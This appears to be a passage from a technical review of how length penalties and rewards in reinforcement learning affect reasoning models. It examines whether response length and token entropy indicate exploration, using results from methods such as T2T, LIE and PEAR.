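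$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\beta\,|y|\,\max\left(\text{acc}(x),\,\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the response length, $\text{acc}(x)$ is the share of the $G$ rollouts that are correct, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With eight rollouts, the penalty per token is seven times as large on a problem the model solves in seven of them as on one it solves in only one.

Even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect in GRPO. Suppose that all eight responses to a problem are correct, and that four lose 0.001 for length and the other four lose 0.002. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same values that right and wrong answers get in an evenly split group. Once the model solves a problem every time, the advantages for that problem depend only on length.

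Other methods delay the penalty until the model is accurate enough:

- *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) compares the model's overall accuracy with a threshold during training. It raises the penalty when accuracy is above the threshold and relaxes it when accuracy falls below.
- *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) rewards responses that stay within a target length. The target adapts during training, and long responses cost more on easy problems.
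- *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) applies a length reward only to problems above a set accuracy, comparing each correct response with the average length of the correct responses in its group.

In tests on DeepScaleR-1.5B, the last of these methods shortened responses considerably with little loss of accuracy, whereas a small token limit shortened them only marginally. Limits had a large effect elsewhere, but DeepScaleR had already been trained with an 8,000-token limit, so a new limit probably had less excess text to remove.

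### Shortening responses without a length penalty

Fatemi and colleagues obtain shorter responses by changing the training problems instead of the reward. In the first of two phases, the model trains on difficult problems, and its responses grow longer because most attempts fail. In the second, it trains on problems it solves at least occasionally. Successes become more common, and PPO's averaging favours short successes.

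The second phase needed only eight problems from the MATH dataset. The researchers applied it to two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, treating their earlier training as the first phase:

| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy, before → after | 1.5B tokens, before → after | 7B accuracy, before → after | 7B tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
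| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |
| Average | 57.0% → 58.4% | 6,848 → 3,119 | 71.6% → 72.1% | 5,249 → 3,149 |

Average length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Fatemi and colleagues report that accuracy was preserved or improved, but the improvement comes entirely from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell slightly on all three mathematics benchmarks for both models.

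The 1.5B model also became less sensitive to temperature. Its MATH500 accuracy at temperature 0 rose from 70% to 81%, matching its score at 0.6. Fatemi and colleagues describe the phases as building ability and then enforcing conciseness, rather than as exploration followed by exploitation. They do not report pass@k at large $k$, so it is unclear whether the concise models can still solve as many problems when given many attempts.

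### Rewarding length on failure and brevity on success

Thickening-to-Thinning (T2T) makes the change from long to short responses separately for each problem. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thickening-to-Thinning*, take the idea from the mathematician Hua Luogeng, who advised students to read a book "thick" by adding to it and then "thin" by condensing it. Their reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1-\alpha\,s\,p & \text{if the response is correct}\\ \alpha\,s\,(1-p) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

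where $s$ is the response length on a scale from 0 to 1, $p$ is the share of correct rollouts for the problem, and $\alpha$ is less than ½. With $\alpha=0.2$, the rewards for short ($s=0.25$) and long ($s=1$) responses are:

| Correct rollouts | Correct, short | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.044 | 0.175 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.956 | 0.825 | 0.006 | 0.025 |

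Under T2T, a correct response always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. Length affects the reward mostly among wrong responses on hard problems and among correct responses on easy ones. Even if all eight rollouts fail, there is still a training signal, which favours the longest.

Lin and colleagues describe the long stage as exploration and the short stage as compression, which consolidates what the model has found. Their pass@64 results are more direct evidence for this than length would be. Replacing GRPO with T2T raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 29.3% to 33.4% and its pass@64 from 48.6% to 56.3%. For Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose from 29.1% to 39.6% and pass@64 from 56.1% to 59.6%. Entropy also stayed higher than under GRPO, although T2T's reward has no entropy term.

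Experiments with parts of the method on Qwen2.5-3B suggest that the reward for long failures does more for pass@64 than the penalty on long successes:

| Training | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@64 | AMC 2023 pass@1 | AMC 2023 pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.4% | 59.9% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Penalty on long successes only | 48.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 72.5% |
| Reward for long failures only | 49.1% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
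| Both, ignoring difficulty | 49.5% | 64.4% | 56.2% | 75.8% |
| Full T2T | 49.8% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

Adjusting for difficulty, the feature that distinguishes T2T from a fixed length reward, added only 0.2 to 1.2 points here.

The formula rewards a long incorrect response whether the extra text contains a new idea or repeats an old one. This hurt the smallest model, a 1.5B distillation of DeepSeek-R1, which tended to fall into repetitive loops on difficult problems. Its MATH500 accuracy was 66.9% with T2T, compared with 68.9% with GRPO. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the model's limited capacity, and suggest that the method needs a model large enough to make use of longer reasoning.

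## What response length reveals about exploration

A short response leaves little room for a second attempt, but a long one may contain many attempts, a single long derivation or the same paragraph repeated. Treating length as a measure of exploration therefore requires evidence that models usually do something useful with the extra tokens.

### Counting distinct sequences

Wang and colleagues make the strongest case for length in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*. They borrow the idea of counting visited states from classical reinforcement learning and apply it inside a single response. Strictly, no state ever repeats there, because each one includes all the text before it. They therefore treat two positions as the same state if the last ten tokens match, and measure exploration by the number of distinct ten-token sequences in a response $y$:

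$$C(y)=\bigl|\{(y_{t-9},\dots,y_t)\}\bigr|\;\le\;|y|$$

In training runs of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and with GSPO, the correlation between this count and response length was above 0.96. Accuracy improved as responses grew longer. Under GRPO, length and accuracy also levelled off together.

Much of this correlation follows from the definition, since the count of distinct sequences cannot exceed the length. Suppose average length grows from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens in equal steps while the share of sequences that are distinct falls steadily from 95% to 80%. The count then rises from 950 to 4,000, and its correlation with length is 0.998, although the text has become much more repetitive.

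The share of distinct sequences is more informative because it is not tied to length in this way. It tended to fall in both real runs, which means repetition took up a growing part of the extra text.

The number of distinct sequences is also a poor measure of how many different ideas a model tries. Changing one token in a repeated sentence can create ten new sequences, so a reworded mistake counts as exploration. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the count directly, it rose sharply at first, but the model then began to write random characters and irrelevant LaTeX symbols, and its accuracy dropped.

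They also argue that models seldom sample long responses, a problem they call the shallow exploration trap. If the end token has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ at every position, the chance of a response of length $L$ is below

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{L-1}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is about 1 in 3,000 for a response of 8,000 tokens. But it requires the probability of stopping to be at least $\varepsilon$ at every position, including the middle of an equation, where a model hardly ever stops. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the bound is 0.99 and excludes almost nothing. The formula therefore does not explain why some training runs stop producing longer responses.

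### Rewarding longer failures

An experiment that deliberately lengthens responses is better evidence than a correlation. Wang and colleagues' method, Length-Incentivized Exploration (LIE), adds a length term to the reward:

$$R_{\text{len}}=\begin{cases}-\eta\,(L_{\text{target}}-L) & \text{if the answer is wrong and } L<L_{\text{target}}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The target is the length of the starting model's response to the same problem plus a fixed increment, and $\eta$ is 0.3/9,000. If the starting model used 1,500 tokens and the increment is 500, a wrong response of 1,400 tokens loses 0.02 and one of 2,000 tokens loses nothing. When every rollout in a group fails, this small difference may be the only signal, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies it.

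A separate penalty discourages repetition. It applies when the same ten-token sequence occurs more than ten times in a response.

The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks and three tests of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Algorithm | Mathematics, without → with LIE | Other tests, without → with LIE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6% → 46.9% | 63.0% → 65.7% |
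| GRPO with clip-higher | 49.9% → 52.6% | 66.1% → 66.1% |
| GSPO | 49.4% → 53.8% | 66.1% → 67.6% |

The paper's headline gains of 4.4 points in mathematics and 2.7 points on other tests come from different algorithms. The first is from GSPO, which gained only 1.5 points on the other tests, and the second is from GRPO. Clip-higher, which has no length term, raised GRPO's mathematics score by 6.3 points, while LIE raised it by 3.3.

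The improvement in mathematics was also smaller for larger models. With GSPO, LIE added 7.6 points for a 1.7B model, 4.4 for the 4B model and 2.5 for an 8B model.

Experiments with parts of the reward show that extra length helps most when the text stays varied. The length term alone improved accuracy, but responses became extremely long and the share of distinct sequences dropped sharply. The repetition penalty alone kept the text varied but short. Combining the two gave the highest and most stable accuracy. When the researchers set the increment to 8,000 tokens from the start, the model fell into repetitive loops and its reasoning got worse.

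Some evidence suggests that LIE's extra text contained real search. Another language model, Claude 3.7, counted 121 cases of backtracking in responses with LIE and 103 with ordinary GSPO. It also mapped the reasoning in 40 AIME samples, and the maps were about 7% deeper and 7% wider with LIE. These differences are modest, and they depend on what one model classified as a new branch. The model trained with LIE also kept improving when it had more tokens at test time, whereas the standard models stopped improving or got worse.

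LIE is therefore good evidence that some models stop too early and that encouraging longer failed attempts can correct this. It is weaker evidence that length is a good gauge of exploration, because the method worked best when a second measure kept the extra length from being wasted.

### Calling longer responses exploration

Researchers sometimes interpret a length curve as a record of exploration. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does so for a method that needs no answer checker. The model earns more reward when its reasoning makes the reference answer more probable. During training, it writes some reasoning from the question alone and some with the reference answer in the prompt. A penalty keeps this mixed training distribution close to what the model would write from the question alone.

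Responses became shorter during training when 90% of the reasoning came from the question alone, and longer when only 10% did. Wen and colleagues describe the shortening as exploitation and the lengthening as exploration, and they found that an even split worked best.

However, they also give a simpler explanation for the shorter responses. Rewards were hard to improve without seeing the answer, so the model instead reduced the penalty by writing less. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe reasoning that is more probable without the answer as "more exploratory", which conflicts with calling training on such reasoning exploitation. A model that already has the answer may also write at length to justify it, without searching. The length curves alone are not enough to decide between these readings.

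### Length and accuracy across methods

More favourable evidence comes from a comparison in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, October 2026). The paper introduced LEAF, which shows the model its last answer and the checker's feedback before each new attempt. After the search, the model learns to answer without this memory.

A search experiment measured how many problems each method solved within 24 attempts. A separate experiment measured the models' accuracy on unseen problems after training. The table averages results for two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Changes in response length are relative to random sampling in the search experiment and to the untrained model in the training experiment.

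| Method | Change in length after training | Gain in test accuracy (points) | Change in length during search | Gain in problems solved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAF | +60% | 4.20 | +17% | 4.88 |
| GRPO | +14% | 2.12 | 0% | 0.09 |
| SEED | +11% | 2.33 | 0% | 0.31 |
| SCoRe | +1% | 0.35 | +27% | 2.89 |
| SDPO | −2% | −0.77 | −1% | 0.21 |
| Imitation of correct answers | −7% | −1.46 | – | – |

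Methods that produced longer responses after training tended to gain more accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.89 across the six methods. This does not show that longer responses caused the gains, because there are only six averages and the methods differ in far more than length. For example, the imitation run used correct answers from LEAF's own search but rewrote them as self-contained solutions, which could have affected both length and accuracy.

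Response length was a less reliable guide during the search. SCoRe, which trains a model to revise its first answer, produced the longest responses, but LEAF solved more problems with shorter ones. Unlike SCoRe, LEAF gave each attempt access to the result of the previous one.

Chen and colleagues also measured repeated mistakes, a more direct measure of exploration. With random sampling on MATH500, 47% of wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. In another test, where the prompt always included the model's previous answer, adding feedback on that answer lowered the rate of repeating the same wrong answer from 62.8% to 35.9%, averaged over three benchmarks and both models.

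### Longer responses without better reasoning

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In the main run, responses grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens over 1,000 steps. The model began to check its reasoning and consider alternatives, and its accuracy improved on both the puzzles and competition mathematics. Length tracked progress in this run, but it may not in others.

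Xie and colleagues then compared two runs with the same algorithm and starting model. In one, accuracy and reward improved substantially while responses became slightly shorter. In the other, responses kept getting longer, but accuracy and reward did not improve. They conclude that growth in length is probably a by-product of training.

The runs also differed in hyperparameters and puzzle difficulty, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length. Hard puzzles could have both lengthened responses and prevented progress. The comparison still shows that sustained growth in response length does not guarantee better reasoning and is not necessary for it.

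A comparison of starting models in the same study supports the same conclusion. Responses grew faster when training started from a base model than from an instruction-tuned one, but the instruction-tuned model remained slightly more accurate.

Counting words that suggest checking is not a reliable substitute either, because such words don't always accompany a useful check. Responses with "verify" or "re-evaluate" received higher rewards than those without, but responses with "recheck" received lower ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that "recheck" often signals uncertainty about the answer.

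Responses can also grow longer because the problem requires a longer solution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained Qwen3-4B on logic problems and controlled how many successive steps each proof required. A proof with more steps needs more text even if the model makes no wrong steps.

The mixture of problems also affected when long reasoning appeared. When the researchers raised the problem depth gradually, long reasoning emerged at broadly similar stages of training for different target depths. It often emerged later and less regularly when they trained only on problems of the full depth. A flat length curve early in training may therefore mean that the problems are still too hard to learn from.

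### A controlled test of length

Nohara and colleagues tested response length more systematically by training families of models. Runs within a family shared a starting model, training data and number of steps, and differed only in the method and strength of length control. All runs had a limit of 16,000 tokens. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell.

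For Qwen3-4B-Base, the decline in accuracy at longer response lengths was clearest on AIME 2024. The best model with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the model without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. A 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 performed best at an intermediate length on four mathematics benchmarks, and the same pattern appeared in coding.

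The researchers checked two simple explanations on the distilled model. Doubling the test limit to 64,000 tokens did not remove the decline, so long responses were not failing merely because they hit the limit. Models with short responses also still did worse when the researchers compared runs after equal training time rather than equal steps, even though those models had completed more steps.

However, the best length varies with the problems. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.3% to 21.5% as responses grew longer, with no decline in the range tested. Qwen3-1.7B similarly improved from 27.4% to 35.6%. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these problems are harder, so the best length may be beyond the longest responses in the study. A penalty that improves results on one year's AIME can therefore lower them on the next year's.

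These runs are a better test than *Logic-RL*'s pair, but they change more than length, because a length penalty also affects which responses training reinforces. The results show which trained models do best, not whether cutting or extending a particular response would help.

### Useful and wasteful variety

To explain why longer responses can lower accuracy, Nohara and colleagues looked at how each model's answers were distributed. They sampled many responses to each problem and found the mode, the most common answer. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the mode is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of responses that give any other answer:

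$$\text{mode leakage}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\bigl(1-p_q^{\text{mode}}\bigr)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of problems and $p_q^{\text{mode}}$ is the share of responses to problem $q$ that give the mode.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. A model that writes short responses solves A 90% of the time. On B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A model that writes long responses solves A 65% of the time and B 45% of the time, and its wrong answers are so varied that none is as common as the right one.

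| | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 25% | 45% |

The long-response model is worse for someone who takes a single answer and better for someone who takes many and picks the most common.

Nohara and colleagues found in many of their experiments that mode accuracy and mode leakage both kept rising with length in the range where ordinary accuracy levelled off or fell. Longer reasoning made the most common answer right more often, but it also made individual responses more likely to differ from that answer.

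Mode leakage on its own does not show whether the variety is useful. On a problem where the mode is correct, every other answer is wrong. On a problem where the mode is wrong, some of the other answers may be correct. The definitions imply

$$\text{mode accuracy}-\text{ordinary accuracy}=W-U$$

where $W$ is the share of all responses that are wrong although the mode is correct, and $U$ is the share that are correct although the mode is wrong. In the example, $W$ is 5% and $U$ is 15% for short responses. For long responses, $W$ is 45% and $U$ is zero.

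The responses in $U$ are useful variety because further training could reinforce these successes. Those in $W$ are mostly wasteful because the model already favours the right answer. The growing gap in the experiments means that $W$ grew relative to $U$, so some of the extra variety in long responses came from the model failing to settle on an answer it could already reach.

This analysis covers final answers only, so low mode leakage does not rule out a varied search.

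### How length and entropy move together

In some comparisons, long responses also have high token entropy. In *PEAR*, Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025) compared reasoning models of different families and sizes and found that those with higher average entropy tended to write longer responses. Entropy was also higher in the reasoning than in the final answer. They interpret the reasoning phase as exploratory and the answer phase as a commitment to one solution.

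To test whether the tokens a model is uncertain about are necessary, Huang and colleagues deleted the highest-entropy tokens from Qwen3-4B's finished reasoning and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy stayed stable or improved when 80% or 60% of the tokens were kept, but dropped sharply at 40% or less. They conclude that the deleted tokens mainly caused excessive exploration. But a word such as "wait" may lead the model to correct a mistake and become unnecessary once the correction is written, so deleting it afterwards does not show what the model would have written without it.

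Their training method is a more direct test of the link. For a correct response, PEAR subtracts from the reward

$$\max\bigl(0,\;\bar{H}_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar{H}_{\text{answer}}\bigr)$$

where each $\bar{H}$ is the average token entropy of that part of the response. The formula contains no length term, yet responses became 37.8% shorter for a 1.5B model and 59.4% shorter for Qwen3-4B. Lowering entropy during reasoning can therefore shorten it, at least on the school mathematics problems used for training.

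PEAR kept accuracy closer to that of the original models than to the level reached with ordinary GRPO. Qwen3-4B averaged 81.1% before training, 80.5% with PEAR and 83.1% with GRPO. Its average response length was 8,614 tokens before training, 3,498 with PEAR and 7,596 with GRPO. Compared with GRPO, PEAR cut length by more than half and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. These scores are based on single responses, so they do not show whether the model lost solutions that it could have found in many attempts.

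Length and entropy do not always rise and fall together. In the GSPO run that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline for LIE, responses lengthened slowly while entropy dropped fast. Adding LIE made responses longer and kept entropy much higher. The model with LIE also produced more distinct ten-token sequences across the whole run, which suggests more variety between attempts as well as within them.

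Doubling the strength of LIE's repetition penalty from 0.3 to 0.6 made responses shorter and entropy fall faster, but final accuracy was nearly the same. The longer responses and slower fall in entropy under the weaker penalty would suggest more exploration, but they did not lead to a clearly better model.

### Token entropy and total entropy

When responses get longer, entropy per token can fall while the entropy of the whole response rises. Responses of 2,000 tokens at 0.3 nats per token have 600 nats in total, twice as much as responses of 500 tokens at 0.6 nats per token. A fall in per-token entropy therefore does not show that a policy's responses have become less varied overall, although part of the total entropy reflects only differences in wording.

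The calculation also depends on how the training software averages entropy. Cui and colleagues average within each response and then across responses, which gives short and long responses equal weight. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.6 nats per token and another has 900 tokens at 0.2. Averaging by response gives 0.4 nats per token, whereas averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives 0.24. Multiplying 0.24 by the average length of 500 tokens gives the correct average total of 120 nats per response, while multiplying 0.4 by the same length gives 200.

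A change in response lengths can therefore change the logged entropy even if the model's certainty in each kind of response stays the same. If the longer response grew to 1,900 tokens at the same 0.2 nats, the average over all tokens would fall from 0.24 to 0.22 nats, while the average by response would stay at 0.4 nats.

Length curves can also mislead because of which responses are averaged. Nohara and colleagues tested a method that samples 16 responses and trains only on the shortest eight. Its responses seemed shorter than the baseline's early in training, but the software was averaging only the eight it had kept.

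In another of their runs, responses got shorter and test scores fell when they updated the model 16 times on each batch of rollouts. The sampling software and the training software had come to assign increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens. With one update per batch, responses got longer and scores stayed stable. The shorter responses in the 16-update run were a symptom of unstable training, but an observer could have mistaken them for a sign of growing efficiency.

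### Reading the two curves together

Length and token entropy are more useful together than separately, but each combination still has several possible causes. When entropy is low, long responses could come from a reliable search, like the Countdown searcher's, or from a repetitive loop. Short responses could come from a model that has learned to solve problems directly, as the $p^k$ model allows, or from one that has lost all but one method.

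Most of the other measurements in the table use responses that training has already produced, but pass@k at a large $k$ is the main exception. All comparisons should use the same prompts, sampling temperature and token limit.

| Length | Token entropy | Possible causes | Measurements that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The model tries more ideas in each response, or its text is becoming incoherent | Count the distinct attempts in a sample of responses, and check what share of responses finish with a valid answer |
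| Rises | Falls | The model has learned a dependable routine of trying and checking, averaging the loss by length favours long failures, or the model repeats itself until it reaches the token limit | Track the share of distinct sequences, compare the lengths of correct and wrong responses, and count responses that hit the limit |
| Falls | Rises | The model has dropped unnecessary text but kept several methods, or it gives up early and guesses | Measure accuracy on hard problems, then pass@k with a check of the reasoning to exclude lucky guesses |
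| Falls | Falls | The model has found a direct solution, a penalty or token limit has suppressed checking, the model has lost alternative methods, or training has become unstable | Compare pass@k and the number of solution methods with an earlier checkpoint, test with a larger token budget, and compare token probabilities between the sampling and training software |
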